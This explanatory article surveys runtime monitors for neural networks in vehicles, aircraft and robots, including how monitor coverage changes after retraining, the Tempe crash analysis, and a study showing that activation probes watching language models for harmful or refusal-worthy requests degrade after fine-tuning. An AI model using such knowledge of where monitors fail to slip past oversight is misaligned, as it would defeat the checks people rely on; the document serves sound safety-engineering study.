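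To build a guard, the researchers ran the network on 5,554 images and marked an output as wrong if it was off by more than 1 m or 5 degrees. A program then searched the network's last three hidden layers for combinations of neuron values that occurred only with wrong outputs. One rule it found had eight conditions, such as "neuron 85 in the first of these layers is at most −0.998". The rule applied to 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them.

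The researchers tested the guard on 11,108 other images, and 82.1% passed. For this test, they sorted the network's estimates into five position classes and three heading classes. Accuracy rose from 62.39% to 65.78% for position and from 69.99% to 76% for heading.

For comparison with the runway monitors, the guard catches 103 wrong headings per 1,000 images, misses 197 and rejects 76 correct ones. Rejecting the same number of images (179) at random would catch 54 wrong headings. The guard therefore does better than chance, but it still misses about two-thirds of the heading errors. Some of the 76 rejected outputs counted as correct may have been wrong by the stricter standard of 1 m and 5 degrees.

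Păsăreanu and colleagues then calculated how these errors would affect an aircraft over several steps. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities, such as the chance that the network outputs "straight" when the aircraft points left. A simple controller turned the aircraft or kept it straight, and a model of the aircraft gave its next position. They counted a failure if the aircraft moved more than 8 m from the centre line or turned more than 35 degrees away from it.

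In this model, it takes at least three wrong readings for an aircraft that starts on the centre line to leave the taxiway, and correct readings in between can steer it back. The guard lowered the calculated probability of both kinds of failure, so a modest gain in accuracy on single images can make a whole system safer.

The guard also seems to cost almost nothing in availability, but this depends on a questionable assumption. When it rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts only after ten rejections in a row. The model treats repeated readings as independent, each with a 17.9% chance of rejection, so the probability of ten in a row is

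0.179¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸.

If glare or a dirty lens caused the first rejection, it would probably affect the next nine images too, and the probability of aborting could be much closer to 17.9%. The calculation also assumes that images in service resemble those in the test, so it doesn't show how the guard would perform in unfamiliar weather.

### Objects the detector missed

Recent work has concentrated on missed objects. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor on photographs in which a detector had missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a large vision network trained on unlabelled images, and raises an alarm when the two disagree.

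Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in the test photographs. With a monitor trained on actual failures and set to a 5% false-alarm rate, it found 84.5% of the people in the photographs the monitor accepted. Three monitors that detect only unusual features raised the figure to just 65% or 66%, so training on failures made a large difference. Part of the gain may also come from rejecting crowded scenes, where there are more people to miss.

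Examples of past failures help most when future failures resemble them, and most of this advantage disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches, paintings and scenes in bad weather. The detector found 34.2% of the people in the images that the new monitor accepted, compared with 32.8% in those accepted by the best of the other monitors.

*TRIM* describes a monitor for a lidar detector in cars. The monitor summarises the values in the detector's early and middle layers over four successive frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, and estimates whether the detector has missed a road user in the area ahead. The detector missed a road user in that area in 918 of 6,019 test frames, or about 153 per 1,000.

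False alarms increase quickly as the monitor becomes stricter. If engineers set it to catch half of these errors, it also rejects about 203 correct frames per 1,000, and the error rate among accepted frames falls from 15.3% to about 11%. If they set it to catch 90%, the error rate falls to about 5%, but the monitor rejects 544 correct frames per 1,000 and the car can use fewer than a third of all frames. The researchers present the monitor as a warning signal that takes little compute but can't assure safety by itself.

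The detector's highest confidence score performed worse than chance as a warning of missed objects. Frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so the detector is more likely to be highly confident about at least one of them.

### What a false alarm costs a robot

Some monitors of robot controllers score much better. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports on a monitor for a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. On 77 failed and 88 successful attempts held out of training, the monitor caught 99% of the failures and raised false alarms on 3% of the successes.

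The results on a physical robot were weaker. The best monitor for a task with a stove caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in eight successes. With so few attempts, its true detection rate could be from about 39% to 94%. In a task with two cups, the best monitor caught 8 of 14 failures. It detected all six attempts that failed on the second cup but none of the four that failed on the first, because those four stopped before reaching any state the monitor had learned.

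Such results may not carry over to another robot. *FailBench* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks each tend to cover one robot, one family of tasks and one definition of failure. It combines 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources and compares thirteen failure detectors on them.

A high detection rate also doesn't establish that acting on the alarms is worthwhile. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, investigated this with simulated robot arms. They measured costs in resets, where one reset means stopping an attempt and preparing to start again, and assumed that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth of a reset. If p is the share of attempts that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor stops, s the saving from each of those stops, and k the cost of each false alarm, the monitor breaks even at a false-alarm rate of

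f* = (p / (1 − p)) × d × s / k.

One controller failed on 13.7% of attempts. A monitor that raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress caught 87.9% of these failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. Stopping then saved 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, mainly because the robot had to start again. The monitor would therefore break even only if it raised false alarms on no more than 1.01% of successful attempts.

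The monitor's false-alarm rate was 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, it would stop about 121 failures, saving 11 resets, but it would also interrupt about 63 attempts that were going to succeed, adding 78 resets. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate below about 3% to save more resets than it added.

The monitors evaluated in this way passed 61 of 75 checks of how well and how early they detected failures, but none of 15 comparisons showed a lower cost for using them than for never intervening. The checks overlap, so these counts are not independent evidence.

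One reason for the discrepancy is that every failed attempt in the simulation ran until the time limit, so elapsed time alone could perfectly separate failures from successes once the attempts were over. A common score for monitors is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen success, with 0.5 being no better than guessing. The progress monitor scored 0.979 over whole attempts, but only 0.637 on the early part alone.

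*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out that this score also doesn't determine how many false alarms a monitor will raise at a particular threshold. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' tests, one learned monitor ranked failures well, but a threshold chosen to give a 5% false-alarm rate gave 26.5% on new attempts.

The response to an alarm also matters. In 14 of 66 failed attempts with one controller, there was a point from which the robot had a reasonable chance of success if it carried on. The number of such attempts rose to 34 when the robot could also use a short scripted recovery, in which it paused, released its grip if necessary and pulled back. Using the script instead of a reset reduced the extra burden of the alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but there was still no clear benefit over never intervening. When the researchers weakened a controller so that it failed more often, a learned monitor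 did reduce the burden in three of six tests.

Because these failures only wasted time, the monitors were useful overall only if false alarms were rare. If each correct alarm prevented damage equivalent to five resets, the break-even false-alarm rate would rise from about 1% to more than 50%, assuming the same failure and detection rates.

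## Does a monitor keep working when the network is retrained?

Detection rates like these describe a monitor together with one version of a network. Developers retrain networks often, for instance on data from a fleet of vehicles, and would rather not measure everything again each time. The multiplication that supports a guard outside the network seems to spare them the work. If a network brings a car into danger h times per million kilometres, and the monitor averts a share c of those dangers, the accident rate is

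h × (1 − c).

The monitor doesn't change, so engineers could measure its coverage c once, in extensive simulation. After each retraining they would only need to re-estimate h, and halving h should also halve the accidents.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call this solution "illusory". The formula holds for any single version of the network, but c depends on which dangers that version causes, and retraining can change those dangers.

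### Why coverage changes

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, had worked out the theory for ordinary programs with error checkers. In a simplified form of their model, the network causes dangers of kind i at a rate hᵢ, and the monitor averts a share cᵢ of them. The overall coverage is

c = (h₁c₁ + h₂c₂ + …) / (h₁ + h₂ + …).

The shares cᵢ may stay fixed, but the weights hᵢ depend on the network. Suppose a van's braking monitor averts 90% of collisions with obstacles straight ahead and 20% of collisions with cyclists cutting in from the side. The first version of the network causes 80 dangers of the first kind and 20 of the second per million kilometres. The monitor averts 72 + 4 = 76 of these 100, so its coverage is 76% and 24 accidents remain.

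After retraining, the network causes 45 dangers, down from 100. Of these, 10 involve obstacles ahead and 35 involve cyclists. The monitor averts 9 of the obstacle dangers and 7 of the cyclist dangers, so its coverage is now 36% and 29 accidents remain. An engineer who still assumed 76% coverage would have predicted 11 accidents.

A fall in coverage does no harm by itself. If retraining had removed the same 70 dangers without adding any, coverage would have dropped to 43%, but accidents would have fallen to 17. Popov and Strigini show that a change to the main component is certain to make the whole system safer only if it corrects some failures and introduces no new ones. Engineers can rarely guarantee this for a neural network, because retraining adjusts weights that affect many inputs at once. In principle, coverage after a change can take any value from 0% to 100%.

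### Five stages of one simulated driver

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this happens with a learned driver. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, they used reinforcement learning to train a single network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands, and saved it at five stages of training, C1 to C5. The monitor had no learned components. It used lidar to find objects, compared two successive scans to estimate their speed, and braked when an object ahead was too close for the car's braking distance.

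Each driver attempted 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random seeds. A run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers recorded every action and replayed the run with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without this limit, an earlier false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the danger, and the researchers couldn't have tested whether the monitor would handle it.

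The table compares the two drivers that crashed least without the monitor. Crash rates are per kilometre.

| Traffic | C2 alone | C5 alone | Coverage with C2 | Coverage with C5 | C2 with monitor | C5 with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
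| Twice as many of both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

C5 crashed less often than C2 at every level of traffic without the monitor, but more often with it. With twice the vehicles, C5 had 26% fewer crashes than C2 without the monitor and 18% more with it. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the monitored C5 crashed 0.174 times per kilometre. Multiplying C5's crash rate without the monitor by the share of C2's crashes that the monitor missed gives 0.107, which is 39% too low.

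Terrosi and colleagues explain that C5 had learned to handle many of the situations where the monitor used to help, and that a larger share of the dangers that remained were too hard for the monitor. They infer this from the totals and did not sort the crashes by type.

Coverage doesn't always fall with training. Between C1 and C2, the crash rate in the lightest traffic nearly halved, from 0.95 to 0.50, while coverage stayed at 76%, so the multiplication would have given the right answer. The monitored C5 was also safer than the monitored C1, C3 and C4 at every level of traffic. C2 was the only earlier network that was consistently safer than C5 when both were monitored, even though C5 drove better without a monitor. The engineers could not have predicted this by testing the networks alone.

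The published rates have no margins of error. Each comes from 600 trips with at most one crash per trip, so the 4% difference between the monitored cars in the lightest traffic could be due to chance. The drop in coverage from 76% to 57% is too large to be due to chance.

The researchers say their result proves that the effect exists, but doesn't establish whether it is common or rare in real vehicles. They trained only one driver, and even at its best it crashed about once every two to three and a half kilometres, far more often than any car on a public road. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication with a more mature driver.

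Their set-up also favoured the monitor by letting it prevent crashes but never cause them. In the two levels with more vehicles, the monitor raised a false alarm in 0.4% of time steps with C1 and 0.8% with C5. At ten steps per second, 0.8% is one such step every 12.5 seconds. On a real road, some of those alarms would cause hard braking in front of other traffic. Terrosi and colleagues suggest that a better driver could also make the car less safe in this way, if it learned bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that set off the monitor.

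They also ask, but do not test, whether using the monitor's alarms in training would make coverage fall further. Penalizing a network for every alarm trains it to avoid the dangers the monitor detects, but not those it misses. Training a network behind its filter, which helps performance, could therefore leave fewer dangers that a partial monitor can detect.

### When multiplying is valid

A different multiplication does survive retraining. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex component that sometimes fails and a second one so simple that it may be "perfect", meaning that it will never fail in a critical way however long it operates. Let p be the probability that the complex component fails when called on, and q the probability that the simple one is not perfect. Then

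probability that the system fails ≤ p × q.

The system can fail only if the network fails and the monitor is imperfect. Whether the monitor is perfect was settled when engineers built it, so it doesn't depend on the situation that made the network fail. The probability of system failure is therefore at most pq, where p is the probability that the network fails and q is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. This bound assumes that an imperfect monitor fails every time the network does, which is the worst case. With p = 10⁻³ and q = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵. Retraining the network changes p but not q.

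Littlewood and Rushby's work began with the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim the code was fault-free. The hard-wired backup was simple enough that such a claim might have been possible. Evidence for a small q could include a formal specification, a proof that the design meets it, and tests without failures. Assessors' doubts about p and q may still be linked, and Littlewood and Rushby treat that uncertainty separately.

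But a monitor has to be perfect against every failure that matters. Popov and Strigini distinguish complete checkers from partial ones, whose specifications leave some failures uncovered. A braking monitor that watches only the lane ahead is partial. Even if built flawlessly, it would miss a cyclist coming from the side. For the requirement "no collisions", its q is therefore 1, and multiplying the network's failure rate by q doesn't reduce it.

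A simplex monitor can still protect against the dangers in its model after the network is retrained, because its guarantee covers any command a network might send. But engineers should check that the proof doesn't rely on unstated assumptions about the old network. The rover in the corridor had small side zones because its network could not output more than 1 m/s, and those zones would no longer be justified if the retrained network had a different last layer. If a monitor takes its distances from a learned perception system, retraining that system also introduces a new source of errors.

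### Patterns recorded from old weights

Box and pattern monitors have a more basic problem, because their stored values describe one set of weights. For example, the pedestrian monitor accepts values from 0.2 to 0.4 for its first neuron. An update could double the weights and the constant that feed this neuron, and halve the weights that carry its value onward. In a network that replaces negative results with zero, every output would stay the same. But the pedestrians that used to give 0.2 to 0.4 would now give 0.4 to 0.8, and the monitor would reject nearly all of them.

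An on-off pattern would survive this change, but it would not survive two neurons swapping places along with their connections. Real retraining is messier than either example. The loss function usually measures only the network's outputs, so nothing in training preserves the inner values the monitor relies on.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how model updates affect linear probes in two open language models, one with about 2 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and requests the model should refuse. Duan trained them on the original models and tested them, unchanged, after twelve kinds of update. The results use the ranking score used earlier for robot monitors, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Duan counted a loss of at least 0.05 as a big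 drop and a score below 0.70 as unusable.

Some updates only stored the weights with less precision, so that the model would need fewer computing resources to run. These updates caused big drops in 1.9% of 840 tests and never made a probe unusable. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, was much more damaging. It caused big drops in 43% of tests when the base model kept its normal precision and in 54% when the base model had reduced precision. It made the probe unusable in about one case in seven.

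The probes for personal information degraded most, with big drops in 57% of tests across all updates, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. One fine-tuning task taught the models to rewrite text without personal details, which may have altered the features those probes read. But the refusal probes stayed comparatively stable after fine-tuning on refusals, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always degrade the monitor for it.

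A small drop in the ranking score can accompany a larger drop in detection. For harmful requests, the median drop in ranking score was 0.024, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the probes caught 10 percentage points fewer of them. If an update raised every probe output equally, the ranking score would stay the same, but more harmless requests would cross an unchanged threshold.

Most of this damage was repairable. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the unchanged probe to the mapped values. In a separate set of 216 cases, this repaired all 111 that needed it. The standard was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half the lost score, but the personal-information probes returned almost exactly to their original score. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98%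 of the loss, which indicates that fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than erased it.

These tests covered two fairly small language models and no vision networks. They used the same test prompts before and after each update, so the mix of dangers never changed. A realigned probe could therefore pass Duan's test and still have the problem that Terrosi and colleagues found.

### Shared blind spots

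Retraining can make that problem worse for a monitor that reads the network's own features. Developers may train the network on the images that the monitor flagged, which is a sensible way to find gaps in the data. The digit monitor, for example, caught 19 of the network's 119 errors. If retraining corrected those 19 and changed nothing else, the network would still make the 100 errors that the monitor had missed. If the monitor still missed them, the share of errors it caught would fall from 16% to zero. The system would be no less safe, but an engineer who applied the old miss rate of 84% to the remaining 100 errors would expect 84 undetected errors instead of 100.

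The remaining errors are also likely to have features that look ordinary. Realigning the features can't restore details the network has learned to discard.

Separate components can also fail in the same situations. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some situations are harder than others, so when one component fails, the situation is more likely to be a hard one, and the other component is more likely to fail too. Suppose 1% of situations are difficult, and a network and its monitor each fail in 10% of those, independently of each other, and never elsewhere. Each fails once in 1,000 situations. If their failures were independent across all situations, both would fail together once in a million, but here they do so once in 10,000, even if they share no features. A monitor that reuses the network's features adds a second reason for joint failure.

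### What to check after an update

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests offered as evidence of reliability use the same version of the software. Measurements of residual hazard and availability cost also apply only to the version tested, because Guerin and colleagues define both for a particular network and its monitor together. How much engineers must redo after retraining depends on the kind of monitor.

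| Monitor | What remains valid | What engineers need to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Proven limiter with its own sensors | The proof, within its model | Check for assumptions about the old network; measure how often the limiter intervenes |
| Fixed monitor for some dangers only | Its response to a given situation | Measure coverage on dangers that the new network causes |
| Box or pattern monitor | The recording method | Record the training data again, reset the tolerance, and measure errors caught and correct outputs rejected |
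| Linear probe | Often the information it looks for | Test it on labelled cases, realign or retrain it, and reset the threshold |
| Latent safety filter, if only the controller changed | The encoder and its danger scores | Recalibrate on hazards that the new controller proposes |
| Output constraint layer | The guarantee that outputs stay in the permitted set | Measure accuracy within that set |

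Duan also trained a program to predict which probes an update would damage, so that developers can check those first, but warns that the prediction must not replace the check. The lower-precision updates still need spot checks.

For the partial fixed monitor, Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers must assess the network and monitor together after every change, which they call much more onerous than assessing each alone. Testing also takes longer as the network gets safer. To be 95% confident that coverage is at least 99%, testers must see the monitor avert 299 dangers in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. That takes about 300,000 hours of driving if the network causes one danger per 1,000 hours, and about 3 million if it is ten times safer.

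Testers can create dangers artificially by injecting faults, but the faults have to resemble real ones. In an example from Popov and Strigini, exposing a computer to the same mix of particles as cosmic rays, but at a higher intensity, produces more faults without changing their kinds, so the measured coverage should also apply in normal operation. There is no such assurance for design faults or for random errors inserted to imitate a network's own mistakes.

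Some evidence from before a change may still count. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, study how a vehicle's record before an update can support claims about the updated version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that such arguments depend on assuming that the vehicle has improved. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a related calculation for a vehicle that moves to a new operating domain with fewer adverse scenarios. In its example, 1,000 scenarios without a failure in the old domain replace about 120 in the new one. To apply this reasoning to a retrained network, an engineer would need grounds to believe that the monitored vehicle had improved. The comparison of C2 with C5 shows that a safer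 network is not sufficient grounds.

Published work gives little evidence of how often monitors decay unnoticed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, many of them for software services rather than physical machines. Forty-five of the 78 gave no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

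## What vehicles, aircraft, industrial plants and medical devices use

Companies that operate automated machines in public have had to divide the work between fixed limits and learned components before researchers agreed on how to do it. Road vehicles are the most informative cases because US investigators have examined one fatal failure in detail and two firms have described their current designs.

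### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had modified, and a human operator was at the wheel. Both Uber's experimental driving system and Volvo's own emergency braking could have braked for her, but Volvo's system switched off whenever Uber's was driving.

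The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or along the next lane | None |
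| 2.6 to 2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert to the operator, plan to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking into the car's lane.

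Fixed limits then prevented a strong response. Uber's system could not brake harder than 7 m/s² or change the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators that it did this because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. If the collision was still unavoidable within the limits after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the severity of the impact.

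The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the woman when the emergency began. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up from zero to 7 m/s², which is longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained. By a rough calculation, braking at once within these limits would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 km/h to about 50 km/h. Police determined that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², on that road. At that rate, it could have stopped from 70 km/h in about 21 m if the brakes acted immediately, but the limits did not permit braking that hard.

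The fallback was the operator, who received no warning when the suppression began. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. But it also called her distraction a typical effect of automation and faulted Uber for not guarding against it. Drivers who rarely have to intervene tend to stop paying attention, so they are a poor fallback for an emergency that lasts a second.

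### Why the car's own braking was off

Volvo's City Safety system used radar and a camera to find vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals in the car's path. It warned the driver and then braked if the driver didn't react. It could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian at up to 69 km/h.

Volvo simulated how this system would have responded in Tempe, using 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because it arrived late enough for her to walk clear, and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and the real car was travelling at about 70 km/h, at the edge of the system's range.

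Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for switching City Safety off. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so each system might misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no way to choose between commands if both systems tried to brake. Both reasons concern how to integrate a second system rather than whether to have one. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of redundancy without fully replacing it.

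According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber solved both problems after the crash by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would have priority in which circumstances. It also ended the one-second suppression, allowed hard braking to lessen an unavoidable impact, and raised the limit on how fast deceleration could change to 20 m/s³. With that limit, braking reaches 7 m/s² in about a third of a second. If the new rules had applied in Tempe and the software had recognised the danger no earlier, the car would have hit the woman at about 35 km/h.

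Uber reported that these changes did not increase false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, so this doesn't show that the original fear was unfounded at 70 km/h.

Better perception made a larger difference than better limits. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its revised software, which recognised the pedestrian 88 m away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. The engineers had already studied this crash, so the software may do less well on new cases.

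Supporters of fixed limits outside the network can cite City Safety as a separate, proven safeguard that would probably have saved the pedestrian's life. Critics can reply that City Safety itself relied on recognising pedestrians. A rule that covered only speed and braking could not have detected her, and the car's actual rules of that kind made the outcome worse.

### A validation layer around a learned driver

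Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, checks the plans of its learned driving system before the car carries them out. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an "independent onboard validation layer" that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision.

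Waymo calls this layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, although it sounds like a hard-coded limiter. The constraints may be fixed while learned software helps judge whether a trajectory meets them. For example, a rule against running a red light is easy to write, but applying it requires knowing which light governs the car's lane.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives more detail on where the layer gets its information. A large model combines camera, lidar and radar data into learned representations, which later parts of the model use to plan. It also produces an explicit record of objects, their attributes and the road layout, which makes it possible to validate trajectories while driving, and signals specifically for that validation.

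Only the validation layer has to work from named variables, so the planner loses no expressiveness. But neither post describes a separate perception system for the validation layer, so it may share the planner's mistakes. If the model that supplies the variables misses a pedestrian, the layer may approve a trajectory that would hit that person. Using three types of sensor makes such a miss less likely, but it doesn't help if the shared model misinterprets the data from all three.

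Waymo's retraining process raises a similar concern. Its driver, simulator and automated critic all derive from the same foundation model, so a gap in what that model can recognise could affect all three. The critic flags poor driving, engineers and algorithms generate better alternatives, and the simulator tests the result. Waymo releases the new driver only after its safety process has found no unreasonable risk. Testing the whole system before each release is the right response to the danger that retraining changes a monitor's coverage. Driving on real roads is a partial safeguard against shared gaps, since a collision happens whether or not the model recognised the hazard.

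Waymo reported in 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. That figure reflects the whole service, including its sensors, maps and choice of where to operate. Waymo's two posts don't state how often the validation layer intervenes, how many of those interventions are necessary, or how many dangerous trajectories it approves, so a reader can't tell whether the layer prevents many crashes or almost none.

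Waymo argues that a layer of this kind is essential. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said that pure end-to-end systems, which turn sensor data directly into driving commands, could not meet Waymo's safety requirements at the scale it operates. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing such systems. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has spent more than 15 years building what its rivals hope to do without. It added that faster progress in AI could prove the rivals right.

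### A conventional system beside a learned one

NVIDIA's driving software, which Mercedes-Benz uses in its CLA saloon, combines two complete systems. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end network does the main driving, and a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++*, from the German technology outlet heise online, describes the learned system as the source of driving ideas and the classical one as the monitor that checks them.

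NVIDIA's design differs from Waymo's published one mainly in perception. NVIDIA describes the second system as a "safety-certified perception and planning stack", so it perceives the road separately from the end-to-end network. If the network misses a parked van, the classical system may still detect it. *Synergistic Simplex* proposes a safety layer with its own independent obstacle detector for the same reason.

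NVIDIA does not say whether the two systems have separate sensors, only that the car has different types of sensor and redundant hardware. If both systems use the same camera, glare can blind both. "Classical" perception may also include neural networks, since engineers have no good hand-written procedure for recognising a pedestrian in an image. In that case the car has a second learned recogniser. Critics of fixed limits say an independent check on perception usually requires one.

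NVIDIA says the safety system keeps the car within defined safety parameters, but its announcements don't list them. TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026) reported that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to "a simpler, safer guardrail system" when the system is not very confident. This resembles a simplex architecture with low confidence as the trigger. If that were the only trigger, the switch would miss errors that the network makes with high confidence. The separate checks that heise online describes could catch some of these.

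The cars have also passed several outside assessments. Kani, in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, lists them:

- Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, gave the CLA its highest overall score of 2025. Its tests include automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping.
- TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, certified NVIDIA's process for cybersecurity.
- NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles conforms to the strictest level of ISO 26262.
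- TÜV Rheinland, another inspection company, assessed the driving software against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems.

A secure operating system and good emergency braking are both valuable, and the evidence for them goes beyond the firm's own claims. But neither result measures how many of the end-to-end network's errors the classical system catches or how often it overrides a correct action.

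The driver is still responsible in the CLA. Its software provides Level 2 automation on the industry's scale from 0 to 5, so the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches and stays ready to take over. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes plans to use the same pair of systems in an S-Class designed to support robotaxis at Level 4, where no human has to intervene under the conditions the system is designed for. The classical system would then have to handle cases that a driver now handles, and a good record in the CLA would not be enough to show that it can.

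### Limits in aircraft

The F-16's automatic dive-recovery system is aviation's clearest success for a fixed limiter. It uses a stored terrain map, which works because mountains stay in place and can be recorded in advance. The same method would not work for pedestrians, because no one can map in advance where they will be.

Aircraft that use a camera to navigate a runway need a different kind of monitor. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) presents one for a network that, like TaxiNet, estimates an aircraft's position and heading. The researchers, from NASA's Ames Research Center and Boeing, based its outline on ASTM F3269, the aviation standard for runtime assurance, and tested the design in a flight simulator.

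A switch normally passes the network's estimates to the controller that steers the aircraft. Meanwhile, the monitor reads the network's outputs and other signals from the aircraft, and can use trusted external data, such as readings from a redundant sensor or the pilot's input. If an important rule is broken, the switch selects a fallback. The fallback could be dead reckoning, which estimates the current position from the last known position, speed and heading, or stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator.

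The simplest rules are range checks on the network's estimates. He and colleagues say that such thresholds are not enough in most cases. If the aircraft is 12 m from the centre line and the network estimates 2 m, the estimate is wrong but plausible, so it passes the check. They therefore add rules about how signals change over time. One rule raises an alarm if the heading error goes above 10 degrees and does not fall to 8 degrees or less within about ten seconds. This rule ignores a brief bad reading, which the controller can correct, but detects a lasting drift towards the edge of the runway.

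People wrote the form of these rules, and statistical analysis of simulated runs helps set their numerical limits. In one analysis, researchers varied the aircraft's starting position and heading and counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the centre line. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet (9 m), about half succeeded at 40 feet, and all succeeded at 50 feet. A limit as tight as 30 feet would therefore interrupt nearly every run, while a loose one might let the aircraft leave the runway before the alarm sounded.

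At 40 feet, runs that started left of the centre line succeeded much more often than runs that started right of it. The researchers suggest looking for the cause in the training data, camera position or controller. Unlike the dive-recovery map, a boundary that depends on such quirks applies to only one version of the system, so engineers would have to recalculate it after retraining the network.

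He and his colleagues presented their monitor as a draft that still needed work before it could support certification. It is evidence of how engineers interpret the standard, not of what a regulator has approved.

### Plants and medical devices

Many hazards in industrial plants and medical devices depend on quantities that a sensor can measure, such as temperature, pressure or dose, so fixed limits are easier to state than they are for road vehicles. These limits can still rule out the best setting. Suppose a neural network sets the temperature of the chilled water in a cooling plant. Anything from 6 to 12 °C is safe, but cautious operators allow only 8 to 10 °C. If 11 °C would use the least energy on a cool day, the network cannot choose it.

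A drug pump is harder to make safe with a fixed limit, because the safe dose depends on the patient's condition. Suppose a network controls an insulin pump with a fixed maximum of 2 units an hour. The maximum prevents an extreme overdose, but a patient who has just exercised may need almost no insulin. If the network misjudges this and delivers 1.5 units an hour, the dose is within the limit but could still lower the patient's blood sugar dangerously.

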